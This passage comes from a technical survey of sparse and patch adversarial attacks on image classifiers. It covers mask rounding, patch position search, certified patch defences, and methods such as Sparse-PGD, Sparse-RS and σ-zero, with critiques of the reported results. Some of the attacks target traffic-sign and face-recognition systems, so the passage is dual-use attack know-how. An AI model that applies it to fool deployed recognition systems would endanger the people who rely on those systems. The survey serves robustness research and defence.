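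Pavlitska and colleagues ran the method with two groups of settings. The "inconspicuous" attack uses a threshold of 0.1 and the "visible" attack uses 0.05. The visible attack also has a weaker ℓ1 penalty relative to the classification loss (0.001 to 1, compared with 0.01 to 4). Both differences tend to make the visible attack's masks larger, but the method doesn't fix the mask size in advance, and they don't report it.

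For the physical test, they printed altered Stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often each network gave the target label. LISA, a dataset of US traffic signs, is reduced here to 16 classes, while the German GTSRB has 43.

| Training data and network | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, small network | 100% | 100% |
| LISA, large network | 52.0% | 61.0% |
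| LISA, network with spatial transformer | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small network | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB, large network | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| GTSRB, network with spatial transformer | 0% | 100% |

The paper's text reports three successes out of four for the networks with a spatial transformer (a component that learns to align the image), which contradicts the three zeros in its table. The perturbations for these networks were almost invisible, which Pavlitska and colleagues suggest could explain the failures.

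The visible attack did at least as well in every row. But it also ran for more steps in the second phase and dropped the colour penalty, so the larger mask may not be the reason. The study's purpose was to compare networks, and in digital tests on eight architectures, the usual traffic-sign networks were easier to attack than general-purpose ones. The study didn't include a random mask or one covering the whole sign, so it doesn't show how much the thresholded mask contributed.

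### What rounding can break

Rounding need not weaken the attack if the classifier is linear and the pattern is fixed. When the fractional mask values add up to k, selecting the k pixels with the largest gains raises the margin by at least as much as the fractional mask does. Rounding can weaken the attack when a pixel's effect isn't proportional to its mask value.

This example uses invented numbers. The image is black and the pattern is white, so each mask value equals the brightness of the blended pixel. The margin starts at −1, and the budget is four pixels. Thirty scattered pixels each add 0.4 times their mask value to the margin, but raising the mask value above 0.1 has no further effect, a limit that two ReLUs can produce. Elsewhere, each pixel of a 2×2 block adds 0.3 times its mask value, with no such limit. The table compares two ways to raise the margin to 0.2. For the group penalty,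 the groups are 2×2 squares, and each scattered pixel is in a group of its own.

| | 30 scattered pixels at 0.1 | 2×2 block at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before rounding | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the mask | 3 | 4 |
| Group penalty on the mask | 3 | 2 |
| Gain after keeping the top four pixels | 0.16 | 1.2 |

An ℓ1 penalty on the mask selects the scattered pixels. A threshold of 0.5 then removes all of them and returns the margin to −1. Keeping the top four instead gives a margin of −0.84. Optimising the perturbation again in the second stage can't make the attack succeed, because making those four pixels brighter has no further effect. It could succeed in the five-pixel example above because pixel 2 still had room to change. The second stage therefore restores an attack only if the remaining pixels can make up for the removed ones.

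With the group lasso penalty, the optimiser selects the 2×2 block, which rounding leaves unchanged. This works only because the faint pixels are scattered across many groups. If 32 of them filled eight other blocks, setting them all to 0.1 would add 1.28 to the margin at a group penalty of 1.6, and the optimiser would again choose them over the one strong block.

A relaxation can also miss pixels that have no effect until they are nearly at full strength. In the handwritten 3, for example, setting the mask to 0.5 at both gaps leaves the ReLU off even when the pattern is fully dark, so the slope is zero.

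*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how well gradients predict the effect of changing a whole pixel. It proves that the prediction can be wrong by at most L·C/2, where C is the number of colour channels and L measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel does. This bound can be large because the change to the pixel is large. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. For two ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would move the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 in the attacker's favour, on average. They actually moved it by 0.02 to 0.05 the other way.

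These measurements come from a search that always uses zero-or-one masks, so they don't measure rounding error directly. But raising a pixel from a small mask value to 1 is a large change of the same kind, so a high fractional score may not predict the pixel's effect at full strength. That is a reason to check the actual loss after rounding.

### Rounding gradually or at every step

Some newer methods try to leave less for the final rounding to break. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace the group lasso with a penalty that comes closer to counting. A group whose squared changes add up to s costs

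1 − exp(−s / (2σ²))

When σ is large, this behaves like a squared ℓ2 penalty. As σ shrinks, the penalty approaches 1 for any group that contains a change and stays at 0 for an unchanged group. At σ = 0.05, a 2×2 block with changes of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.9997, almost the same as a block with changes of 1. The total penalty for the eight faint blocks in the illustration would then be about eight times the penalty for the strong one.

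The method starts with σ large enough to make the penalty convex, runs 200 iterations, reduces σ (usually by half) and repeats. The early steps still favour spreading the change over many pixels, because the penalty resembles ℓ2. As σ shrinks, the optimiser may move to fewer groups, but the convergence proof guarantees only a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the best solution.

The penalty leaves some changes close to but not exactly zero, so the method rounds the image to the usual 256 brightness levels. This removes changes smaller than about 0.002, which is far below the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 in the traffic-sign study. The method then runs the model on the rounded image and, if the attack no longer works, starts over with more weight on the classification loss. Heshmati and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, but the restarts make a high rate likely, so the number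 of changed pixels is a better test of the method.

Attacks that use smooth penalties of this type can still do worse than other sparse attacks when the budget is fixed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero, which also minimises a smooth substitute for the pixel count, and PGD₀, which projects each step onto the ℓ0 budget. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, both attacks failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as a standard combination of three sparse attacks. σ-zero may have failed more often partly because it searches for the smallest perturbation and has no fixed budget.

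*PhysPatch* (2025), a patch attack on multimodal language models, spreads the rounding over many steps. Each pixel has a continuous score, which rises when the gradient indicates that including the pixel in the mask would help the attack. The method keeps the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold and raises the threshold step by step until the mask is small enough. It also updates the patch's contents, so it can adjust the remaining pixels after each cut. The scores never fall, though, so a pixel that was useful only at the start keeps the score it gained then.

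Two methods round at every step. *Fast LapSum* (2026) gives each pixel a continuous score but runs the model only on images with the K highest-scoring pixels selected. Selecting the top K has no useful gradient, so the method updates the scores with the gradient of a soft mask instead (a straight-through estimator). *Location Matters* (2026), which protects photographs of faces against image generators, does the same with a mechanism adapted from Sparse-PGD. Because every mask used to run the model fits the budget, a faint perturbation spread over thirty pixels can never be counted as a four-pixel attack. But the gradient comes from the soft mask, so it can poorly estimate the effect of adding a pixel to the mask or removing one.

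## Fixing the shape and searching only for the position

An attacker can avoid the problems of rounding by fixing the mask as a square patch of a set size and searching only for the best position.

A square of p×p pixels fits into an n×n image at (n − p + 1)² positions. A 50×50 patch has 175² = 30,625 positions in a 224×224 photograph, fewer than the photograph has pixels. If the mask could be any set of 2,500 pixels, the number of possible masks would have more than 4,300 digits.

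With so few candidates, an attacker who already has a pattern to paste can run the model once at each position and keep the best one. The set cover reduction from the NP-completeness proof doesn't apply here, because it requires an attacker who is free to select any combination of squares. Adding patches gradually restores this freedom. Two 50×50 patches have about 469 million pairs of positions, and an attacker who may place many one-pixel patches faces the original problem again.

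Fixing the shape can also make the mask much larger than necessary. Suppose the two gaps in the handwritten 3 are single pixels, ten rows apart. A mask with no fixed shape needs only those two pixels, but the smallest square that covers both has 11×11 = 121 pixels. So even if a square fails at every position, a scattered mask with the same number of pixels, or far fewer, might work.

Square patches sometimes work better than irregular ones of the same size, as in *BadPatch* (2024). But those patches contained random noise, so the result is weak evidence about patterns optimised for their shape.

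### Why certified defences assume a fixed shape

The small number of positions also helps defenders. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change its output on a particular image, and the proof has to cover every position. PatchCleanser, one such defence, hides parts of the image behind blank squares, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

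For example, a 32×32 patch has 193² = 37,249 positions in a 224×224 image, but 36 blank squares of 64×64 pixels are enough for at least one to hide the whole patch wherever it is. Each square hides the patch at 33 positions along each axis, so six overlapping squares per axis, or a 6×6 grid, cover all the positions.

PatchCleanser classifies the image 36 times, each time with a blank square covering a different position, and outputs the label if all the results agree. If they disagree, it takes each masked image that received a minority label and adds each of the other squares, one at a time. It outputs the minority label if none of these additions changes it, and otherwise outputs the majority label.

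The guarantee holds for any image that the model, before an attack, labels correctly under every blank square and every pair of blank squares. Checking this takes 666 runs of the model, 36 for the single squares and 630 for the pairs. During an attack, one blank square hides the patch completely, so the model receives only clean pixels and blanks and gives the correct label, whichever second square PatchCleanser adds. A wrong label therefore can't be unanimous in the first round. It is rejected in the second because one of the added squares hides the patch, and the model then gives the correct label instead.

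CertMask, a later defence, needs only one round, so the number of runs grows with the number of blank areas instead of the number of pairs. Its blank areas cover each possible patch position several times. Both defences have to be set up for the largest patch that might be used. If an attacker splits the same number of pixels between opposite corners of the image, no 64×64 square can hide them all.

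### Trying every position

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured how much position matters by moving ready-made patches across photographs. Their benchmark, PatchMap, uses ten patterns from an existing collection, each designed to make classifiers output a particular class. Kimhi and colleagues did not optimise the patterns again for each position, so PatchMap shows the best position for a given pattern, and a pattern made for that position might do better.

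PatchMap pastes each pattern onto all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at three sizes (50×50, 25×25 and 10×10), moving it two pixels at a time. For each placement, it records the label and confidence that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, outputs.

It is unclear how much of this design the published results cover. Kimhi and colleagues report over 1.5×10⁸ forward passes (runs of the model) in the abstract and 1.1×10⁸ in the main text. The full design has about 1.5×10¹⁰ placements, even excluding those that would extend past the edge of the image. These totals would be consistent if each pass processed about 100 images, but Kimhi and colleagues also describe the first release as about 100 million predictions, which is under 1% of the design.

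The table shows how often two of the patterns changed ResNet-50's label on images it had classified correctly. Any wrong label counts as a success. In the last column, an image counts as a success if at least one position changed its label.

| Pattern and size | Fixed position | Random position | Guided by segmentation | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50×50 | 32% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
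| Plate, 25×25 | 15% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Electric guitar, 50×50 | 27% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Electric guitar, 25×25 | 16% | 19% | 22% | 82% |

Even the 10×10 patches, which cover 0.2% of the image, worked in at least one position on about 70% of images. Some of these successes may owe little to the pattern, since covering an important detail with anything could change the label, and the search makes thousands of attempts per image. A plain grey square would have been a useful comparison.

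The better pattern also depends on how the attacker chooses the position. At 50×50, the plate does better than the guitar at a random position but worse at the best position. An attacker who chose between them by testing both at random positions would therefore pick the wrong pattern for a full search.

Trying every position takes thousands of runs of the attacked model per image, so Kimhi and colleagues propose a shortcut that doesn't run it. They use a segmentation model to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to an object rather than the background, then choose the position where the probabilities under the patch have the highest total. In their examples, most of the vulnerable regions were on the object, but large parts of the object were not especially vulnerable.

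Kimhi and colleagues report that this shortcut gains 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions. In their detailed results for the 50×50 plate, the gain over random positions was only about 6.5 points on average across four standard classifiers. The gain over fixed positions was about 13 points, but these were a weak baseline that did worse than random positions. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, the gain was 3 points over random positions and 8 over fixed ones. With 25×25 patches, the gain over a random position was only two or three points in nearly every test.

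For the larger plate on ResNet-50, the shortcut closes about a sixth of the gap between a random position and the best one. In the table's other rows, it closes less than a tenth. The segmentation map does not depend on which classifier the attacker is targeting. The model that produces the map was trained on a dataset with only 20 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it may label many of ImageNet's objects as background.

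### Scoring the positions, then optimising the pattern

Optimising a new perturbation at every position takes a lot of computation. *IAP* (Invisible Adversarial Patch; Dutta and Zhang, 2025) instead chooses one position using a score that takes little computation, then optimises the perturbation there. Its main version requires white-box access.

The score of a position is a sum over the pixels i that the patch would cover:

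G = Σᵢ Jᵢ / Sensᵢ

J comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region contributes to the model's label. Sens estimates how easily a person would notice a change. Dutta and Zhang define it as roughly one divided by the variation between neighbouring pixels, so it is high in smooth areas and low in textured ones. Dividing J by Sens is therefore roughly the same as multiplying J by the variation. For example, a smooth region with J = 0.9 and variation 0.1 scores 0.09 per pixel, while a textured region with J = 0.6 and variation 0.3 scores 0.18. IAP would choose the textured region, although the model relies on it less.

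The second stage starts from the original pixels at the chosen position. It minimises a loss that rewards confidence in the target label, penalises confidence in the original label and penalises visible changes. Each update multiplies a pixel's three colour channels by the same factor, which changes its brightness but keeps its basic colour. The process stops when the model is 90% confident in the target label, or after 1,000 iterations.

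Dutta and Zhang tested IAP on four ImageNet classifiers with "toaster" as the target label and an 84×84-pixel patch covering 14% of the image. It succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of images. In a study with 28 participants, people identified the altered image in 4.2% of IAP's pairs, compared with 94.5% for a version of PGD confined to a patch. IAP also evaded six defences designed for patches, with success rates between 78.6% and 100%.

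These results are good evidence that IAP's patches are hard to see, but they don't show that its choice of position makes the attack stronger. LaVAN, which doesn't score positions, used highly visible patches of the same size and succeeded on 93.6% to 100% of the images, so a better position could have raised the success rate only slightly.

The score can also miss the best position. IAP computes it on the unaltered image, using the original label, so the score contains no information about where a pattern for "toaster" would work best. Finding the best position by optimising a pattern at every one would take about 7.5 million iterations per image, since an 84×84 patch has 19,881 positions and the second stage took 379 iterations on average on one of the classifiers.

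### How a pattern depends on its position

The best position for one pattern may be a poor one for another. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied this with 1,000 face images and several face-recognition models, fixing a patch at various positions and optimising its contents. The patterns tended to resemble the nearest facial feature, so a patch near an eye came to look like a differently shaped eye.

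They then tried each pattern, unchanged, at every permitted position on the face. The successful positions clustered around the one the pattern was made for. In a related test, shifting finished patches by five pixels reduced the success rate from 96.7% to 79.2% on one model and from 72.1% to 53.1% on another.

If an attacker optimises a pattern first and then searches for a position, the search is likely to end near the starting position, even if a different pattern would work better elsewhere. Choosing the position first avoids this bias, but the attacker has to choose it without knowing the final pattern.

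### Alternating between mask and pattern

One response is to alternate between updating the mask and updating the pattern. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) did this in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* for object detectors, which find and label objects in an image. Their mask consists of up to ten rectangles, each with an adjustable centre, width and height. The mask's values fade smoothly from 1 to 0 at the rectangles' edges, so that gradients can be used to move and resize them.

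At each of 2,000 steps, the method adjusts the rectangles with the pattern fixed, then the pattern with the rectangles fixed. Zhu and colleagues avoid updating both at once because the best value of each depends on the other, which they say can make the search unstable. A penalty on area grows at every step, and some rectangles shrink to nothing.

They compared this search with a single patch fixed at the centre of a person. Under an area limit of 10%, the search hid 63.6% of people from the detector Faster R-CNN, while the fixed patch hid 10.5%. On another detector, SSD, with a limit of 7%, the search hid 63.1% and the fixed patch hid 53.0%.

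The comparison changes the number of patches as well as their positions. Four patches at fixed positions hid 36.0% of people from Faster R-CNN, but when the search placed five rectangles instead of ten, they hid only 22.4%. Spreading the area over more pieces may therefore account for much of the gain.

The fading edges also complicate the area limit. A rectangle with a nominal width of s changes pixels across a width of 1.5s, and the same is true of its height. Zhu and colleagues' area penalty uses only the nominal width and height. If their reported areas are calculated the same way, the attack could change up to 2.25 times as many pixels as reported. The fixed patches have hard edges, so they don't change pixels outside their nominal area.

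### Searching for both at once

Wei and colleagues search for the position and the pattern together when the target model returns only an identity and a confidence score. Searching over every pixel value as well as the position would take too many queries, so they compute the pattern with gradients from other face-recognition models, called surrogates, that the attacker can inspect. They then search only over the position, the weight of each surrogate and the step size of the gradient attack.

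A neural network assigns probabilities to the possible choices. In each round, the method samples five combinations, computes a pattern for each, and queries the target model. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the network so that combinations with good scores become more likely. Positions that cover the eyes, mouth or other key features have a probability of zero.

The table compares this method with five others. It averages the results over six tests, which combine three target models with two goals: making the model misidentify a person and making it output a chosen identity.

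| What the attack searches for | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a fixed pattern | 39.0% | 520 |
| Pattern at a fixed position, using surrogates | 42.1% | none |
| Pattern at a fixed position, using queries | 46.8% | 2,620 |
| Position and pattern, alternating | 55.1% | 2,030 |
| Position and pattern, in two steps | 61.7% | 2,330 |
| Position and pattern, simultaneously | 65.6% | 34 |

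All three methods that search for both a pattern and a position do better on average than those that search for only one. The evidence that simultaneous search beats the alternatives is weaker. Simultaneous search led the two-step method by one to seven percentage points in each test, but the two methods build their patterns differently. The two-step method learns a dictionary of textures in advance, then searches for a texture and a position.

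The alternating method was originally a white-box attack. Wei and colleagues adapted it by estimating its gradients from queries, while their own method gets gradients from surrogates without querying the target. That could explain much of the difference in query counts. A fairer test would give all three methods the same surrogates and the same way of making patterns.

Wei and colleagues also ran their method with the surrogate weights and step size fixed, so that it learned only the position. It succeeded 69.8% of the time on average, and learning the other settings raised that rate. This average must cover different tests from the table, since it is higher than the full method's 65.6%. The position-only version still computes a new pattern for every position it samples, so the test doesn't show how well a position chosen for one pattern works with another.

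*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) tests separate search more directly, on models that estimate distance from a single photograph. One version of the attack optimised a pattern over a whole car, froze it, and then searched for the shape and position of a smaller patch. This made the attack much less effective, because the pattern was made for the whole car and didn't match the smaller shape. The two-stage methods described earlier avoid this mismatch by optimising the perturbation again after they choose the mask.

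### IMPACT: a joint search followed by refinement

An attacker can also use a joint search to find the mask and then refine only the pattern. Wei and colleagues tried this on the model FaceNet, aiming to make it output a chosen identity. The joint search alone succeeded 72.8% of the time and took 27 queries on average. Refining the pattern at the position it found raised the success rate to 87.4% but took 1,311 queries. The same refinement from a random starting pattern at a fixed position succeeded only 50.5% of the time and took 2,874 queries. The joint search supplied both a position and a starting pattern, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

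*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) follows the same order but does not fix the shape. Its attack chooses the shape, location, number and contents of the patches without using gradients. The contents of a single 50×50 colour patch are 7,500 numbers, so *IMPACT* describes each candidate attack with a compressed code with far fewer variables.

The first phase uses differential evolution to search for the mask and its pattern at the same time. This method keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. Because each candidate includes both a mask and a pattern, the search can keep a position that works only with a particular pattern. A separate procedure merges neighbouring regions into connected, irregular patches that would be practical to print.

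The second phase keeps the mask and refines only its contents. It uses an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the current pattern and moves towards the better ones. Because it no longer compares masks, it can refine the pattern in finer detail. But it can't correct a poor mask from the first phase, and the compressed code may leave out masks that would have worked better.

Yang and colleagues report that IMPACT significantly outperforms several leading attacks, and they credit the joint optimisation of all these choices. Comparisons with other attacks can't show by themselves that joint optimisation caused the improvement, because IMPACT also allows irregular shapes and several patches. Isolating the effect of the joint search would require comparing the first phase with a version that chooses the mask with a fixed pattern, using the same code, number of queries and second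 phase.

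## Methods that update the mask and the perturbation together

An attacker with white-box access can update, in the same loop, both the mask and the perturbation it multiplies, whereas a two-stage method holds one fixed while it searches for the other. With joint updates, a pixel can leave the mask when it is no longer needed and return later with a different value.

The two factors do interfere with each other, though. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss, and the loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness at one pixel. By the chain rule, the slope is 2M with respect to the pixel's perturbation δ and 2δ with respect to its mask value M. If the pixel is outside the mask, M is 0, so gradient ascent leaves δ unchanged. If δ is −0.3, which darkens the pixel, the mask slope is −0.6 and gradient ascent keeps the pixel out. If δ were 0.3, the mask slope would be 0.6 and the pixel would move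 towards the mask. Whether a pixel seems worth including can therefore depend on a perturbation that the search hasn't optimised yet.

### SAPF and SAIF

Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, proposed an early joint method, SAPF, in 2020. They write the attack as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value:

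minimise over δ and M:  ‖M·δ‖₂² + λ·L(x + M·δ, y_tar)

subject to:  every entry of M is 0 or 1, and the entries add up to k

L is a loss for the target label, as in RP2. The mask has one entry for each colour value, so changing all three channels of a pixel uses three of the k entries.

To use gradient descent on this problem, Fan and colleagues replace the rule that each mask entry must be 0 or 1 with two continuous rules. With two mask entries, the allowed masks are the four corners of a square. The first rule keeps the mask inside the square, and the second keeps it on the circle through the four corners, so only the corners satisfy both. With N entries, the square becomes [0,1]^N and the circle becomes a sphere of radius √N/2 around the point where every entry is ½. The new problem has the same solutions as the old one, so it is no easier in the worst case.

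SAPF handles the two rules with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each rule its own copy of the mask. One copy stays inside the square and the other on the sphere. In each round, ADMM moves each copy to the nearest point its rule allows, then adjusts the mask to reduce the loss and stay close to both copies. Variables called multipliers accumulate any remaining differences between the mask and its copies and push those differences toward zero. SAPF alternates between this mask update and ordinary gradient descent on the perturbation.

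SAPF can take up to 240,000 gradient steps for one image. It runs up to ten rounds, each with 2,000 steps for the mask and 2,000 for the perturbation, and repeats the search up to six times to find a suitable λ. Fan and colleagues say that SAPF always converged in their experiments, although they can't guarantee that it will.

Others had less success with SAPF. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) report in *SAIF* that it failed at every budget they tried on ImageNet. In *Sparse-RS*, the classifier ResNet-50 mislabelled 18 of 100 ImageNet photographs after SAPF attacked them with a budget of 50 colour values. Imtiaz and colleagues report an error rate of about 25% for a ResNet-50 with no attack, so SAPF may have caused few or none of the 18 errors.

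SAIF, Imtiaz and colleagues' method, relaxes the mask so that its entries can take any value from 0 to 1, provided they sum to at most k. It updates the mask and the perturbation at the same time with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which makes a linear approximation of the loss, finds the allowed point where that approximation is best, and moves part of the way there. At that point, the mask has ones at the k entries with the most favourable slopes, or at fewer entries if fewer than k slopes are favourable, and every perturbation value is at its upper or lower limit.

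For example, suppose k = 2 and the current mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). If the second and third entries have the most favourable slopes, SAIF moves the mask towards (0, 1, 1, 0). A quarter of the way there, the mask is (0.75, 1, 0.25, 0). Its entries still add up to 2, but three are now non-zero. The relaxed budget therefore limits the sum of the mask values, not the number of changes to the input. A mask with fractional entries still needs rounding.

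In targeted attacks on the classifier Inception-v3, SAIF succeeded on 84% of ImageNet images when it could change at most 200 of an image's roughly 268,000 colour values. The next best method tested succeeded on 18%. SAIF did much worse on models trained to resist attacks, where Zhong and Liu found that it got stuck in local optima.

### Sparse-PGD, step by step

Sparse-PGD, the attack by Zhong and Liu, also multiplies a mask by a perturbation, but it runs the model only with zero-or-one masks. Each pixel has a continuous score that determines whether the pixel is in the mask. After random initial scores and perturbation values, each iteration has five steps:

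1. Run the model on x + M·δ and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Move the perturbation values by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
3. Move the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Set the mask to one at the k pixels with the highest scores and to zero elsewhere.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, replace all the scores with random ones.

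The third step, like Fast LapSum, uses the gradient of a smooth function of the scores. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or the iterations run out.

The random redraw is needed because most changes to the scores don't change the mask. Suppose k = 2 and the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. Raising the third score to 0.65 leaves the mask unchanged, but raising it to 0.75 replaces the second pixel in the mask with the third. A search whose scores change only slightly can therefore keep the same mask for a long time.

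Sparse-PGD comes in two versions, which differ in the second step. The projected version updates the perturbation only at the k pixels in the mask. This matches the image the model receives, but a pixel outside the mask keeps its current value, even if that value is in the wrong direction. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the smooth function of the scores instead of the mask, so it also updates pixels outside the mask and can improve their values before they enter it. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at exploiting a good mask and the unprojected version as better at exploring new ones.

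### Random swaps, and a test that combines attacks

Sparse-RS (sparse random search) needs no gradients, only the model's scores, which it uses to compute a margin. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the highest score among the other classes minus the original label's score, so the attack succeeds once the margin is above zero.

Sparse-RS starts with k random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour, one of the eight in which every RGB channel is 0 or 1. At each step, it restores some pixels in the mask to their original values and gives random extreme colours to the same number of pixels outside the mask. It keeps the new image only if the loss improves. Pixels that stay in the mask keep their colours, so the search can change a pixel's colour only by removing the pixel from the mask and adding it again later.

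Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels as the search proceeds. With k = 20 and a starting share of 80%, it swaps 16 pixels at first and one at a time near the end. Every candidate has exactly k changed pixels, so the search needs no projection or rounding. Against a VGG network on ImageNet, with a limit of 150 changed pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image. It took 171 queries on average, and half the images needed 25 or fewer.

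Random search can beat attacks that use gradients. When attacks were limited to changing 50 pixels per image, ResNet-50 mislabelled 95.8% of ImageNet photographs under the random search Sparse-RS and 81.2% under the gradient attack PGD₀.

Zhong and Liu combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in a test called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations, but only on images that the previous attacks failed to break. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change up to 20 pixels per image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

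| How the model was trained | No attack | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against small changes to every pixel | 87.4% | 40.4% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Against changes with a small ℓ2 norm | 89.8% | 48.0% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Against Sparse-PGD itself (sAT) | 84.5% | 76.6% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

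The last model appears to withstand 20-pixel attacks on three quarters of the images when tested with Sparse-PGD alone, but Sparse-RS more than halves that figure. This is probably because training against Sparse-PGD made the model's gradients misleading, which weakens an attack that follows them but does not affect random swaps.

### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use no separate mask. Their attack adjusts a single perturbation, and the mask is wherever that perturbation isn't zero. In place of the ℓ0 norm, they use

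Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),  with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, close to the 1 it would add to a true count of changed values. A change of 0.1 adds 0.91, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged value adds nothing. Because the sum varies smoothly, gradient descent can reduce it.

The objective adds this sum, divided by the number of colour values, to a loss that is zero once the model mislabels the image. While the attack is failing, gradient descent mostly reduces this loss. Once the attack succeeds, only the sparsity term has a nonzero gradient, so gradient descent shrinks the perturbation until the attack fails again or the run ends.

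When Cinà and colleagues removed every component except the smooth count, the attack changed every colour value by a small amount. σ-zero therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the attack succeeds and falls while it fails. σ-zero keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changes.

Early steps are large enough that a colour value reset by the threshold can re-enter the mask. Each step moves a value by at most the current step size, which shrinks during the run. Once the step size is smaller than the threshold, no unchanged value can pass the threshold in one step, so the mask can only shrink unless the threshold drops again.

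On a standard ImageNet classifier, σ-zero changed a median of 5 colour values. The next best attack changed 7 and took nearly 200 times as long. Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS under fixed limits on how many colour values an attack could change, and σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations.

σ-zero did worse than sparse-AutoAttack in the earlier tests on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, which come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Those tests counted pixels, which probably explains part of the difference. A budget of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed colour values, but σ-zero has no reason to put three changes in the same pixel instead of three different ones.

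### Pixel attacks as local search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all these attacks as forms of local search. Each search maintains a set of k pixels and a value for each. A proposal rule generates a change to the pixels, the values or both, and an acceptance rule determines whether to make it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them. Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and accepts only improvements. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), proposes changes using the gradient and accepts or rejects them based on the actual margin.

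How useful the gradient is depends on how well it predicts the effect of changing a whole pixel. The paper's error bound, mentioned earlier in connection with rounding, comes from a short calculation. The gradient gives the slope of the margin at the current image. Let v be the change to one pixel, and suppose the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a fraction t of the change, the predicted rate of improvement is wrong by at most L·t·‖v‖². Adding up these errors from t = 0 to t = 1 gives at most L·‖v‖²/2. Each of the pixel's C channels moves by at most 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C, and therefore

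|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ L·C/2.

For a colour pixel with L = 0.2, the error can be up to 0.3. If the gradient predicts a gain of 0.5, the actual gain is between 0.2 and 0.8. If it predicts a gain of 0.1, adding the pixel may lower the margin by up to 0.2. The attacker can be sure that one pixel is better than another only if their predicted gains differ by more than 0.6.

The same calculation explains why gradients work well for attacks that change every pixel slightly. Moving a pixel's channels by 0.01 instead of 1 makes the predicted effect 100 times smaller and the error limit 10,000 times smaller. A sparse attack can't use such small steps because it changes few pixels and usually has to change each one by a large amount.

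The paper doesn't estimate L, and the slopes of a ReLU network can change abruptly. The bound therefore explains why the gradient can be misleading, but measurements are needed to find out how often this happens.

### How much greedy acceptance can gain

A simple model shows why the acceptance rule matters. An image has N = 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful. The mask contains k = 20 pixels, and the attack succeeds when at least 10 of them are helpful. Each helpful pixel raises the margin by the same amount, and the gradient does not indicate which pixels are helpful.

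A search that accepts every step has to come across a successful mask by chance. The probability that a given mask has at least 10 helpful pixels is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7×10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4×10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 of the 20 pixels. Such a search therefore needs about 7×10⁷ steps or more.

Now suppose the search swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. If the mask has j helpful pixels, a swap improves the margin when it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels outside. The probability of this is

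(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

The first improvement to a mask with no helpful pixels takes about 20 steps on average. The tenth takes about 45 because fewer swaps help by then. All ten take about 300 steps in total.

The difference is so large because greedy acceptance keeps partial progress. This works only if each helpful pixel raises the margin by itself. If the first nine helpful pixels left the margin unchanged and only the tenth raised it, a greedy search would have no partial progress to keep.

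The paper offers some evidence for the assumption. On the networks it tested, it measured the effects of adding one pixel, of removing another, and of doing both. The sum of the separate effects correlated with the combined effect at 0.95 to 1.00. This supports treating single swaps as additive, but it doesn't test whether the effects of ten or twenty pixels also add up.

### The five rules of GRS

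The paper ran a trial search on 12 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models, stopped it at various points and compared the gradient's predictions with the actual effects. The results led to five rules:

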